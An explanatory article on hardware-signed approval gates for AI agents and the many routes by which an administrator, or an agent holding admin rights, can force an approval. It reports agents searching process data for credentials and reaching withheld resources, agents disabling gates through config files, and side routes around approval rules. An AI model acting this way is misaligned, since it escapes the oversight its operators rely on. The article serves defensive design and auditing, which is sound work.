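# Hardware-signed approvals without an administrator override in AI oversight systems

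## What an approval gate is and what "no override" can mean

An approval gate is the part of a system that holds an action until a required approval exists. Organisations place these gates around AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as sending email, moving money, editing files and running commands. An agent takes most actions without pausing, but waits for a person to decide on the few that could do serious harm. The practice is common. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

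Many gates accept a click or a typed "yes", but a stricter kind accepts only a hardware-signed approval. The approver, a person with the right to approve or refuse the action, signs with a private key that never leaves the signing device. Someone who steals the approver's password still cannot produce that signature.

An administrator is any person or software with privileges to configure, repair or update the system. Administrators are a harder case because somebody has to install the gate, patch it and enrol new approvers, and the privileges for that work are often enough to run a gated action without the required approvals. Any way of doing so is an override path. A promise of "no administrator override" can mean at least three things, some much harder to keep than others.

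### One request, from the agent to the log

Suppose an AI company has tested a new model for dangerous capabilities and stored the test questions, the model's answers and the scores in an evaluation archive. An outside auditor has agreed to review the archive, and an AI agent that manages the company's files asks to copy it to the auditor's storage. Some of the answers could help a person build a weapon, and nobody can recall a copy once it has been sent. The head of evaluations, a security engineer and a company lawyer may approve the copy, and two of the three must sign. This requirement, m approvers out of n, is the quorum. One administrator runs the platform.

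The agent submits its request, and the gate's software turns it into an action record, an exact, machine-readable description of what the approval will cover, including the file, the destination and the expiry time. The software sends the record to the three approvers. Each reads the request on a screen and either refuses or approves by touching a signing device. The devices' signatures go to the enforcement point, which checks them and is the only component that can let the action run. In the example, it is also the only component with the credential for writing to outside storage, so the agent cannot make the copy itself. Once the enforcement point has valid signatures from two different approvers, it makes the copy. The log records the request, each signature and the copy.

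The administrator works from a dashboard that lists pending requests. The dashboard also holds the settings for who the approvers are, how many must sign, which kinds of action need approval, and which version of the software runs.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) describes gates that run inside the agent's own software, where an approval is only a signal from other code on the same computer. An agent with command-line access could start a second process in advance to supply the approval while the agent itself is paused. Kodathala and colleagues therefore put their gate on a separate host, and it executes only the description it has stored, whatever the agent sends afterwards.

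### The cryptography and the hardware

A hash function turns text or a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. If one character of the action record changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two records with the same hash. An approver who signs the hash therefore commits to the whole record.

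A private key produces a digital signature, and the matching public key checks it. The enforcement point needs only the public key, so it can verify an approval without being able to create one. A valid signature proves that the key signed this hash, but not that the key's owner read the request first.

A passkey is a key pair of this kind used on the web, and WebAuthn is the standard that browsers, websites and signing devices follow. CADE's *W3C publishes Web Authentication Level 3 as a web standard* explains that the private key stays on the user's authenticator, the device or program that signs, while the website receives the public key. At sign-in the website sends a random challenge, and the authenticator signs it once the user consents.

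To turn a sign-in into an approval, a designer replaces the random challenge with one that commits to the action record. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed credential system for AI agents, does this with an ordinary WebAuthn signature over a hash, and existing authenticators need no change. The same design lets a person sign a standing mandate that lists what an agent may do until an expiry date. The agent then needs fresh approval only for actions the mandate singles out, such as the archive copy in the example.

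However, not every passkey is tied to hardware. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current version of the standard, permits authenticators that run as software on a general-purpose computer, and it covers synced passkeys, which are copied between a consumer's devices. A hardware-signed approval needs a device-bound passkey, such as one on a USB security key that an employer mails to its staff. Kodathala and colleagues also stress that the authenticator signs the challenge but does not display it, so the approver sees whatever the web page shows.

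Servers also have keys, and a company might keep the enforcement point's own signing key in a hardware security module (HSM). *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes an HSM as a physical device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys and does the processing that involves them. The HSM prevents a thief from copying the key, but it will sign for any caller with the right permission, and an administrator may be the person who grants permissions.

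An enclave is a hardware-isolated area whose code and memory the machine's operator is not meant to read or change. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) calls this a "trusted execution environment". Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* describes the purpose as reducing the need to trust the cloud provider's operators and other actors on the customer's own side. The platform's administrator belongs to the second group.

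Attestation is signed evidence from hardware. It can show which code an enclave is running, or where a key came from and what kind of device holds it. Without attestation, the enforcement point cannot tell whether the private key matching a given public key is stored in a security key or in a file on the administrator's laptop. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a sound approval protocol requires a trusted device that the agent cannot reach, and that the device must also be able to attest that it generated the key.

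With these pieces the rule at the centre of the gate fits on one line. Let A be the action record, H the hash function, and pk₁, pk₂ and pk₃ the three approvers' public keys. The enforcement point runs A only if

valid signatures over H(A) exist under at least 2 of the keys {pk₁, pk₂, pk₃}.

The cryptography makes the signatures hard to forge, but everything else in the rule is ordinary data and code on a machine that somebody administers: the list of keys, the number 2, the program that applies the test, and the credential used to make the copy. An administrator can therefore force the copy by changing or using one of these, without forging a signature.

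### Three claims that people confuse

The easiest claim to make is that the dashboard has no force-approve button. Developers make this true by leaving the function out of both the screen and the programming interface behind it, and an inspector can check by reading that code and trying the requests it accepts. Leaving the function out prevents accidents, removes a temptation, and stops an intruder who has reached only the dashboard, provided that the dashboard's settings offer no way around the gate. Usually they do offer one. In the example, the administrator could enrol two new keys, keep both, and sign twice, or could fetch the storage credential and copy the archive by hand. Breckenridge and colleagues make the same point about agents, which can disable a gate outright if they can write to its configuration files.

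A much stronger claim is that no single person can force an approval by any route. For this to be true, every route has to require a second person, including adding an approver, lowering the quorum, installing new software, replacing a lost key and using the storage credential. One overlooked route makes the claim false, and each software update can open a new one, so whoever makes the claim has to recheck it after every update. The requirement also makes daily work harder, since the administrator can no longer repair certain faults alone. Two people who collude can still force the copy, and everyone still has to trust the makers of the security keys and the processors. One person may keep the power to stop an action, because stopping an action doesn't force an approval.

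The formal research on approval gates does not yet establish this claim. Breckenridge and colleagues require two properties: the service that performs the action must accept an honest human's approval, and no adversary can make it accept an approval that the human did not grant. They prove that no protocol achieves both if the human can reach the service only through a computer that the agent controls, because the service cannot tell the human's approval from the agent's imitation. Adding a suitable trusted device outside the agent's reach makes both properties achievable. But the proof assumes that the service is honest, executes exactly the approved action and decides for itself which actions need approval.

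Kodathala and colleagues check their design with Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, and they also assume that the gate's host, policy, credentials and stored data can be trusted. These assumptions are fair when the threat is a rogue agent on another machine, but an administrator works inside the trusted part of the system. The results apply to administrators only once somebody has shown that no administrator can alter the service alone, which is what the "no override" claim asserts.

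Under the remaining claim, an administrator may be able to force an approval, but not without being noticed. This requires a record that the administrator can neither edit nor suppress, and a person outside the administrator's control who reads it. The gate's own log is not enough, because an administrator who copies the archive directly with the storage credential bypasses the gate and leaves no entry in the log. Somebody has to compare the storage system's list of copies with the signed approvals and raise an alarm over any copy that lacks two valid signatures.

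Signatures help here because an outsider can check them without taking the company's word. But Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software frameworks that run agents and their tools, and by their reading of the programming interfaces, none produces an approval record that a third party can verify. Detection also comes late. An alarm within the hour may be nearly as good as prevention for a payment that a bank can reverse, but for the evaluation archive it mainly helps to identify who was responsible.

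A gate can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. For example, a dashboard might have a force-approve button that lets one person release any action at once in an emergency, but alerts the auditor and the board so that nobody can use it in secret. A gate with no button and a strict quorum would look better to a buyer, but it is worse in most respects if the administrator can quietly edit the approver database.

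### Who might force an approval

A dishonest administrator has valid credentials, knows the system, may have physical access to the servers, and can wait for a convenient moment such as a maintenance window. But the administrator is also a known employee with something to lose, so a reliable alarm may deter them even where no technical barrier exists.

An outsider who steals the administrator's account has the same privileges on the system but fears exposure less, because the thief may be in another country and may need only a few minutes. Alarms still help the company respond, but they deter such a thief poorly, so the company has to rely more on prevention. If the signing device requires a touch, a remote thief can't use it unless an approver falls for a deceptive request.

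The administrator may also be an AI agent. Companies give agents operations work, and an agent that deploys software or resets accounts holds administrator credentials. If the agent that requests the archive copy can also edit the approver list, it can approve its own request. In its marketing, IBM warns that an agent with valid credentials can execute high-risk actions at machine speed. Agents may also look for credentials nobody gave them. Breckenridge and colleagues recount that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, searched low-level process data for credentials and reached resources that Anthropic had withheld.

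Breckenridge and colleagues assume in their model that an agent cannot easily press a physical key. They assume less about the human approver, because a language model can mislead approvers and some may be glad to delegate the chore to the agent. The stronger version of their protocol is meant to remain secure even if the approver tries to hand approvals over to the agent.

A senior executive may have no account on the platform but can still give orders to the administrator or the approvers. If the executive tells the administrator to use an override path, the attack depends on the same weaknesses that a dishonest administrator would exploit, so closing those paths defeats both. If the executive tells the head of evaluations and the lawyer to sign, the gate works as designed, because their signatures are genuine and complete the quorum. No check on the machine can tell whether they agreed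 or only obeyed, so the protection has to come from the choice of approvers. In the example, at least two of the three keys would have to go to people whose jobs the executive does not control, because any two approvers who obey can complete the quorum.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest argument for taking such senior insiders seriously. People who seized power in the past needed many helpers, who could refuse, leak or resign. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do the helpers' work, so a handful of people at the top of an AI company or a government would no longer need anyone's cooperation. The report singles out AI systems that are loyal to particular leaders rather than to institutions, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities for a few people.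 Its proposed remedies include rules against AI assistance with a seizure of power, audits for hidden loyalties, and oversight of the projects that build the most capable systems.

The argument concerns future systems that can replace large numbers of skilled staff, and much of it is conjecture. It still applies to approval gates, because the administrator and the approvers are helpers in this sense, people who can stop something by refusing. If a company gives the administrator's credentials to an obedient agent, the administrator can no longer do that. An objection from ordinary management is that executives answer for the company and need to be able to overrule a subordinate who is slow or mistaken. A gate can allow this if it requires the executive's decision to appear as an approval under the executive's own name. It should not let the executive act under the approvers' names or without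 a name.

### What vendors offer in 2026

Companies can already buy parts of such a gate. In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 (an identity-service company) and Yubico (the maker of the YubiKey security key) presented a joint approval flow for AI agents. Trade press coverage included Biometric Update's *AI agent identity and next gen enterprise authentication prominent at RSAC 2026*. The description below is the vendors' own account.

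A "policy-driven consent engine" examines each action that IBM's agents propose, and routine actions proceed. For a high-risk action, Auth0 sends a request to the responsible person through a separate channel, using the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard. According to Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, this lets the agent pause for an answer without disrupting its workflow. The request includes details of the action, which in IBM's example is a transfer of $500,000 to a named vendor. For the highest-stakes actions, the person must also tap a YubiKey.

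Kaul, who leads identity management at IBM Consulting and co-wrote Yubico's longer description, lists actions that might need such approval: transfers above a threshold, dealings with new counterparties, access to highly sensitive documents, code deployments to critical systems, and security measures that could interrupt a service. The archive copy would fall under sensitive documents. According to the vendors, the tap proves that the approver is physically present, ties the approval to a verified identity, and produces an authorisation that nobody can replay or manipulate remotely.

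IBM and Yubico offer no test results for these claims. A tap shows that somebody touched the key. Neither company specifies which data the key signs, so it is unclear whether the tap also commits that person to the $500,000 and to this vendor.

Yubico announced a second integration the same month, with the access-management company Delinea. It combines "Role Delegation Tokens", which are authorisations backed by a YubiKey, with Delinea's software for controlling what agents may do while they run (Yubico, 2026). In Yubico's sales material, its product chief, Albert Biketi, says both parts are needed because hardware attestation alone is "a signature with no enforcement point" and runtime enforcement alone gives no proof that a human was present.

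In July, Yubico (2026) began shipping YubiKey 5.8, a hardware key it intends partly for approving AI actions. It has only preview support for the WebAuthn signing extension, which would let web applications request signatures on documents and workflow steps through a standard interface. The company's FIPS series, for buyers who need US government validation, stays on the older 5.7.4 firmware.

None of these vendors promises a gate without an administrator override. IBM and Yubico insist that human authorisation must be "enforced cryptographically, not simply recorded in logs after the fact", but they do not specify who may edit the consent engine's policy or who may enrol or replace a key. The policy determines which actions are sent to a person for approval. If one administrator could reclassify copies to outside storage from high-risk to routine, the agent could send the evaluation archive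 out without any approver receiving a request.

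## Finding every path by which an administrator can force an approval

Reclassifying the archive copy as routine is one override path, and the dashboard shows only some of the others. To find the rest, a team can start from the action's effect and work backwards to the people who could cause it.

### Working backwards from the effect

The effect is the outcome the gate exists to control. In the example, the contents of the evaluation archive reach storage outside the company. The name of the agent's command is a poor place to start, because other commands, or a person working without an agent, can have the same effect.

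The team then lists everything that can cause the effect, including direct causes, such as a credential that can write to outside storage, and indirect ones, such as the power to edit the approver list or publish a new version of the gate. For each cause, the team asks what could change it, then what could change that, until it reaches something nobody in the company can change alone. It also records who can trigger each cause without help, including people who lack the permission today but could grant it to themselves.

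Let c(p) be the smallest number of people who can complete path p. No single person can force the effect only if

c(p) ≥ 2 for every path p.

Listing every way that data can leave a system reveals paths that a team would miss if it started from a button in the interface. Vault is Google's service for searching and exporting an organisation's data. Google (2025) added an option that makes an export wait for a second administrator if somebody starts it in the Vault interface. Exports through the programming interface (API) need no second approval, so customers' existing automation keeps working. A team that started from the export button would overlook the API and wrongly conclude that every export needs two people.

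Agents can take such side routes too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rule that requires approval before an agent emails an outsider. The agent adds the outsider to a meeting instead, so the rule never applies. The paper proposes attaching the approval requirement to a capability, in this case sending something externally, so that every tool with that capability triggers the same request. Someone has to maintain the list of each tool's capabilities, and that person belongs in the inventory.

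Checking that a gate exists is not enough either. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested public workflows for n8n, a tool that automates tasks across online services. They ran each workflow with the same content, once choosing Approve and once choosing Reject, and intercepted its calls to outside services to see what it would have done. Of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, four carried out the protected action after Reject. Three never checked the reviewer's answer, and the fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote the status "Approved". All four passed a check that looked only for a gate in the source. The researchers picked workflows with approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 is not an estimate of the failure rate for workflows in general.

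### The archive example, path by path

The search usually finds more administrators than the one shown on the dashboard. A help-desk worker who replaces lost security keys counts as an administrator, and so do a database engineer who maintains the gate's stored requests, a developer who publishes its updates, and a cloud engineer who manages the storage accounts.

| Override path | Who can start it alone | Remedy |
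|---|---|---|
| Press a force-approve button | Platform administrator | Remove the function from the screen and the API |
| Switch the approval rule off | Platform administrator | Require the approvers' signatures to switch it off |
| Lower the quorum | Platform administrator | Require the existing quorum to sign any reduction |
| Add an approver, or reset an approver's device | Platform administrator, help-desk worker | Require existing approvers to sign each enrolment and replacement |
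| Mark the request as approved in the database | Database engineer | Ignore the stored status and check signatures over the action record just before the action runs |
| Make the copy with the storage credential | Platform administrator, cloud engineer | Give the credential only to the enforcement point, and require a second person to issue another |
| Reclassify the copy as exempt | Platform administrator | Require approval by default, and gate every addition to the exempt list |
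| Replace the checking software | Platform administrator, developer | Require a second person for each release, and attestation of the code that runs |

Deleting the button closes the first row. The other seven stay open, six of them to the platform administrator.

Lowering the quorum is a slightly weaker path than the others, because cutting it from two to one still leaves the copy needing one approver's signature. An administrator who is also an approver can provide that signature. If the software accepts a quorum of zero, the copy needs no signature, which amounts to switching the rule off.

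The remedies also depend on one another. Requiring two approvers' signatures to switch the rule off achieves little if the administrator can first enrol two keys of their own. A quorum setting also achieves little if the database engineer can edit it directly in its table. A company that adopts only some of the remedies should therefore not expect each one to remove an eighth of the risk.

Involving a second person is a small burden for a quorum change, which a company might make once a year. It is a larger burden for software updates and lost keys, where a delay can leave an approver unable to sign.

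### Force buttons and off switches

Some products include the override deliberately. GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, can hold a deployment until a reviewer approves it. In March 2023, GitHub gave administrators a way to bypass the rules on a deployment environment, such as the live version of a website, and described it as "break glass" (GitHub, 2023). The bypass is on by default (GitHub, *Deployments and environments*). To use it, an administrator presses "Start all waiting jobs", selects the environments, enters a comment and confirms (GitHub, *Reviewing deployments*).

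A project can disallow the bypass for an environment, which disables the force function there. However, according to GitHub's *Managing environments for deployment*, repository administrators configure the environment, including this setting and the list of reviewers. An administrator who disallows the bypass can therefore allow it again. The setting still prevents a hasty click, since anyone who wants to bypass the rule must change the configuration first.

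Other products have no force button but let a privileged user turn off the approval requirement. Dynamic, a user-management service, can require a second administrator to approve the removal of a user's multi-factor authentication devices, the only action the feature covers so far. Only an organisation's owners can turn approval mode on or off, and the documentation advises an owner to turn it off if a change is urgent and nobody else can review it. Pending requests then expire, and the owner can make the change directly. Dynamic presents the feature as protection against a single compromised administrator account. Under the documented rules, it protects against a compromised ordinary administrator account but not a compromised owner account.

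Google Workspace, the company's suite of office services, has a similar switch. According to Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*, a "super administrator" can turn off the approval requirement for the whole organisation or for single settings, and the instructions include no step for a second approval. After the requirement is turned off for the whole organisation, existing requests stay pending, but new changes to the same settings no longer create requests.

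The obvious remedy is to require approval for changes to the approval rules themselves. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* documents this for a payments service. Besides refunds and changes to bank accounts, a customer can require approval for creating, updating or deleting an approval rule and for inviting an administrator. Since users cannot approve their own requests, an administrator who wants to delete the refund rule then needs a colleague's approval. This protection is optional, and by default administrators can create and edit rules without approval.

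Stripe's security history logs the deactivation of a rule separately from an update, but the documentation's list of changes that can require approval includes only creation, updates and deletion. If deactivation does not count as an update, an administrator could switch a rule off alone. A customer needs to test this before relying on the documentation.

### Words such as "mandatory"

A rule may be easier to bypass than its label suggests. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* covers Sentinel, a language for writing policies that software must satisfy before it makes a change. An advisory policy only warns. A permitted user can override a soft mandatory policy, but a hard mandatory policy must pass unless someone removes it. Anyone allowed to delete policies can therefore still bypass a hard mandatory policy, even though it has no override control.

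HashiCorp's Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from configuration files, has another such path. *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* describes a setting for a group of policies that lets permitted users override any failure in the group, even of a hard mandatory policy. This setting takes precedence over the individual policy's enforcement level, so an auditor who reads only a hard mandatory policy would wrongly conclude that no one can override it.

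The meaning of "mandatory" also depends on which policy framework the product is using. Under the framework that HashiCorp calls Terraform policy, a failed "mandatory" policy stops the run until somebody fixes the cause, and a separate "mandatory overridable" level allows exceptions. Under Open Policy Agent, which the product also supports, any user with the override permission can get past a failed "mandatory" policy.

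### Exemptions and new approvers

A rule applies only to the actions that somebody has placed under it. HashiCorp lets customers exclude a project from a policy group, so a user who controls the exclusions can avoid a policy without editing it. On GitHub, a workflow that names a nonexistent environment creates it, usually without any protection rules, so anyone who can edit the workflow file can create an unprotected environment. On the free plan, GitHub also ignores a project's protection rules after the owner changes it from public to private, even if the owner only meant to limit who can read the code.

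According to Stripe's *API keys*, the person who creates a restricted key can tag it as belonging to an autonomous agent, and default approval rules then apply to it. Stripe offers approval for payouts, outbound payments, outbound transfers and currency conversion only when the request comes from a tagged key. These rules are a sensible way to catch an agent's mistakes, but they do not restrain an administrator who can create an untagged key.

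The harm an omission can do depends on whether the gate allows or holds unlisted actions by default. If it allows them, an administrator can exempt an action by leaving it off the list or renaming it. If it holds them, the omission causes a delay that somebody will notice. Approvers will then get extra requests until the list is complete, and a stream of trivial requests may lead them to approve without reading.

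Enrolment needs the same care. Kodathala and colleagues describe an attack in which someone registers a passkey for a person who has none yet and approves actions in that person's name. Their gateway prevents an agent from doing this by requiring a one-time token, sent to the user through a separate channel, to register the first passkey. When they removed the assumption of controlled enrolment from their formal model, the prover found the attack again. Their software includes a command-line tool for creating enrolment links, so a company that adopted the design would have to add whoever can run that tool to its inventory.

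### A lock that administrators cannot open

Object Lock, a feature of Amazon's S3 storage service, is the strictest of the documented products, although it controls whether files can be deleted or overwritten rather than approvals. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In one, governance mode, a user with a special permission can remove the lock or delete the file early. The request must include an explicit bypass instruction, but the web console adds it by default.

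In compliance mode, no user can delete the file before its retention period ends, not even the root user, who controls the whole account. Nobody can change the mode or shorten the period, though a permitted user can lengthen it. The only way to delete the file early is to delete the AWS account.

An approval gate could copy this one-way rule. A single administrator could raise the quorum or require approval for more actions, but could not reverse either change. The drawback is that mistakes also become hard to undo. A customer who sets too long a period in compliance mode has to keep the file until it ends, which is one reason AWS suggests testing the settings in governance mode first.

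The lock also protects only one version of a file from deletion. People can still add new versions, and someone could still copy a locked evaluation archive out of the company. Amazon operates the lock, so the customer keeps its own administrators from overriding it by trusting an outside company. For the archive gate, arranging an outside operator might be easier than dividing power perfectly among a few employees.

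| Product and protected action | What one privileged person can do | Strictest documented setting |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic: removing a user's authentication devices | An owner can turn approval mode off | No setting that binds owners |
| Google Workspace: selected administrator settings | A super administrator can turn approval off | No setting that binds super administrators |
| Stripe: refunds, bank accounts and other listed actions | By default, an administrator can edit the rules | Rule changes and administrator invitations need a second person |
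| GitHub: deployments | By default, an administrator can force waiting jobs | Bypass disallowed, but repository administrators control the setting |
| AWS Object Lock: deleting or overwriting a file version | In governance mode, a permitted user can bypass the lock | In compliance mode, no user can bypass it before the date |
| HashiCorp Terraform: infrastructure changes | A permitted user can override some failed policies | No override, but removing or excluding the policy remains possible |

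These descriptions come from documentation, not from attempts to break the settings. Only Stripe and Object Lock let a customer limit its own most privileged users, and Stripe's limits depend on the customer choosing the right rules.

### Approvals stored as data

Many gates store the decision in a database field, which the program that performs the action reads. A person who can write to the database may then be able to approve a request or replace the action attached to an existing approval. Kodathala and colleagues tested the second possibility in their October 2026 audit of ten agent runtimes.

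The researchers wrote a small test program for each runtime and replaced the language model with a stub that gives fixed answers, so that a model's behaviour could not affect the result. They ran nine of the ten runtimes this way and reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw, because it needs a working model. One runtime had no approval mechanism and two others had two each, which produced twelve sets of results. The audit excludes three proprietary coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, whose test procedures the researchers wrote but did not run.

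To see whether somebody could change an action after its approval, they considered two kinds of access. The weaker was permission to resume a paused run through the documented interface, and the stronger was permission to write to the runtime's state store. They did not count it as a failure if an approver edited the action while reviewing it.

The researchers could measure this property for eight mechanisms. Three resisted both kinds of access: the OpenAI Agents SDK, the code-execution gate in AutoGen, and the Python kit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Google's ADK resisted attempts to change the action through the resume interface, but a person who could write to its session store could substitute a different action. LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and a gate in CrewAI failed, though they rate the CrewAI failure as low severity.

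The database engineer in the archive example has the stronger kind of access. Only three of the eight mechanisms hold against that engineer, and only in the sense that the approved action stays the same. The audit found that runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags, which don't prove who set them.

Restoring an old state is a variant of the same path. In five of the mechanisms, the runtime used up an approval after one execution, but rolling back the run's state and resuming it made the action run again. An administrator who restores a backup could repeat an approved payment, even by accident. Deng and colleagues found a related fault in a later version of Agno. In their banking tests, a user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved another, but the software still made the first transfer in four runs with each of three models.

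Kodathala and colleagues find that no runtime produces a record a third party can verify. They class this finding as a judgement and exclude such judgements from their measured counts. They also build a competing gateway that does produce signed records. But the claim is easy to check, because one runtime that emitted a signed approval would refute it.

These results all describe the approval functions as the runtimes supply them. A careful team can close several of the gaps, for example by giving each stored approval a single-use identifier and letting only a trusted service resume a run. Checking the approvers' signatures just before the action runs is the more direct remedy for the database path.

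### Credentials and software behind the gate

The storage credential is the shortest path in the archive example because it bypasses the gate. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that any person, agent or system holding an account's secret key can do anything in the account. Restricted keys limit each holder to chosen functions, so the company could give its reporting software a key that can read the archive but not write to outside storage.

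An administrator who cannot see the existing credential may still be able to create a new one, so the inventory has to include the power to issue credentials and grant permissions, both at the storage provider and at the gate. GitHub can withhold an environment's stored secrets from a job until a reviewer approves the job. An employee who diverts the job to a new environment avoids the reviewer but does not get those secrets.

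Repairs are a more innocent reason to use the credential. Deng and colleagues found that CrewAI recorded approvals but, after certain pauses, never scheduled the approved work. In their tests, it failed to run 336 of 672 approved actions, though it correctly blocked all 672 rejected ones. A user who has been waiting for an approved copy will ask the administrator to make it by hand. If the company allows that, staff need direct access to the credential, and a copy made without approval looks much like a repair. A better procedure is to resubmit the signed approval to the enforcement point, which can check whether the action has already run.

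Anyone who can replace the checking software can remove all the other protections at once. The inventory should therefore cover the developer's release account, the build system, the configuration files loaded at startup, and the operating system. Two-person releases and attestation make such a replacement harder, but someone also has to administer their keys and settings.

### Testing the inventory

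Each row of the table can become a test. A tester receives exactly the privileges of the person in that row and tries to make a file arrive without two valid signatures. The test uses a separate copy of the system and a harmless file in place of the archive. A colleague checks the destination storage rather than the gate's log. The team should also run the test system with proper approvals, as Deng and colleagues did with their n8n workflows, because otherwise a system that never copies anything would pass.

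A fault needs to be tested again even after an update that is supposed to fix it. An earlier report found that in Agno versions up to 3.0.9, someone could change an action after it was approved. Kodathala and colleagues ran the same test on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, and the substitution worked on all three, so a company that upgraded to either later version would have been wrong to cross the path off its list.

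Passing every test shows only that the listed paths are closed to the people listed beside them. Somebody who did not build the gate should therefore make a second list before seeing the first. If it includes a path that the first list missed, there may be others that both lists missed.

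## Binding each approval to one exact action

The database engineer in the archive example can force the copy by changing one word in the stored request from "pending" to "approved", because the enforcement point cannot distinguish that edit from the lawyer's decision.

A signature in that field is much harder to fake. The engineer could delete it or copy an old one, but making a new one requires the private key inside the lawyer's security key. The company can give the public key to the auditor, the board or anyone else who wants to check the signature.

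Some cryptographic checks cannot prove to an outsider which device produced an approval. With a message authentication code, one program computes a short code from a message and a secret key, and another program checks it by repeating the computation with the same key. Anyone who can check such a code can therefore also produce one, including the administrator of the machine that does the checking. When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the passkey with such a code in a formal model of their gateway, their other main results still held, but an outsider could no longer establish that the approver's device had produced the approval.

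A signature also protects only what it covers. If the lawyer signs "I approve run 318", the engineer can change what run 318 does without invalidating the signature. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, European rules on remote payments already address this problem by requiring the payer's code to be linked to the amount and payee that the payer sees. A change to either must invalidate the code. More than two details matter in an archive copy, so the approver's signature has to cover the whole action record and the conditions of the approval.

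### The signed message, field by field

| Field | In the archive example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the action record | Covers the operation, the file, a hash of its contents, the destination and the requesting agent | Somebody changes the destination after the approval |
| Approval identifier | Request 2041 | A signature for one request also releases a later, identical one |
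| Nonce | A fresh random number | An identifier that repeats, for example after a restored backup, revives an old signature |
| Expiry | 16:00 today | Somebody uses a forgotten approval months later |
| Policy version | A hash of the approval rules in force | A signature given under a strict rule counts under a looser one |

Before hashing the record, the software has to put it into canonical form, so that the same action always produces the same bytes. Otherwise, two programs can write the same data with different field order or spacing, and the hashes would not match. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), an internet standard, defines a single way to write data in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit departs from JCS by writing decimal numbers in Python's own style. Kodathala and colleagues tested the toolkit and found that three of their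 five sample numbers would hash differently in a checker written in another language. This fault cannot turn a refusal into an approval, but it might prevent an auditor with independent software from confirming a genuine approval.

The record must also have only one meaning. In one attack, an agent sends two amounts, 10,000 and −10,000, so that a program that adds them gets zero and raises no alarm. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built accepts at most one amount per action and refuses any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list. It also writes file paths out in full and splits shell commands into separate arguments. Somebody has to write and maintain a definition for every tool, and until a tool has one, each use of it needs approval.

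*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a design for agents that sign documents with a key held in hardware. An operator can register the hash of the intended document before the agent reads anything, and the system then rejects any other document within a millisecond. Sambrook and Sovio also used a language model to judge requests from details such as the file name. When an attacker substituted a file called "contract_v2_final_approved.txt" for "contract.txt", the model approved it in all 60 trials.

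The archive's record should include a hash of the archive itself. Hashing a large file takes time, and if anybody adds a test result while the approvers are deciding, the hash changes and the approvers have to start again.

The policy version prevents a signature given under one set of rules from counting under another. Suppose the lawyer has signed and the administrator then lowers the quorum from two to one. Without a policy version, the lawyer's signature is now enough. If the signature covers a hash of the old rules, the enforcement point can detect the change and refuse the action. A hash works better than a version number because somebody could edit the rules without changing the number. The drawback is that every rule change cancels all pending approvals. An administrator can also still lower the quorum before asking the lawyer to sign, so rule changes need their own controls.

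*Agent Authenticator* has a comparable field. Each message an agent signs includes the hash of the mandate it is acting under and a counter that only goes up. When a person approves a specific action, their signature also covers that message, so an agent cannot present the approval under a different mandate.

The approver must also have the right to approve this kind of action. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may authorise what, treats this as a separate test, because an approval cannot make up for missing authority. Under this protocol, approving one action does not change the agent's standing permissions, so a similar action later needs the same check.

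### From request to execution in ASU

ASU, short for Agent Step-Up, is the gateway of Kodathala and colleagues. It stores requests, serves the approval page, checks signatures and executes actions, so it includes the enforcement point. With A for the action record and H for SHA-256, it computes

h = H(JCS(A))

c = H(JCS(M))

M is a JSON object with five fields: a fixed tag, the hash h, the approval identifier, the nonce and a value g. The result c is the challenge sent to the approver's passkey. The tag marks M as an approval, so nobody can pass off a signature made for another purpose as one. The expiry time is inside A. g is empty unless the approver ticks "allow similar", which creates a grant, a limited permission for later actions of the same kind. ASU's challenge has no policy version, so a company that wants one would have to add it.

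Without named fields, one signature could stand for two approvals. If the software just joined the values together, identifier 12 with nonce 345 would give the same text as identifier 123 with nonce 45.

With a passkey, the browser puts c and the page's web address into a small data file, and the device signs a hash of that file along with some data of its own. The signature therefore commits to c, which commits to h, which commits to every character of A.

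A request then passes through six steps:

1. The agent, which holds only a session token, sends the gateway a tool call and sometimes an explanation.
2. The gateway turns the call into an action record, computes h and applies its policy. The policy can allow the call, refuse it or require approval.
3. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores the record and gives the agent an identifier. The agent receives neither the challenge nor the text that the approver will read.
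4. The approver opens a page that the gateway serves to the approver's phone. The page describes the stored record and asks the phone's authenticator to sign c.
5. The gateway checks the signature against the approver's public key and the expected web address. It also requires the device to have verified its user, and it keeps the signature as a receipt.
6. The agent tries again with the identifier. The gateway changes the approval's status from "approved" to "consumed" and executes the record it stored in step 3. If the agent sends the arguments again and their hash differs, the gateway returns an error and nothing runs.

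The status change in step 6 is a single, indivisible operation. Otherwise, two retries arriving together could both read the status as "approved" and both run the action. However, a crash at the wrong moment can use up an approval before the action has happened, and the approver then has to sign again. This is annoying for an archive copy, but for a payment it is much better than paying twice.

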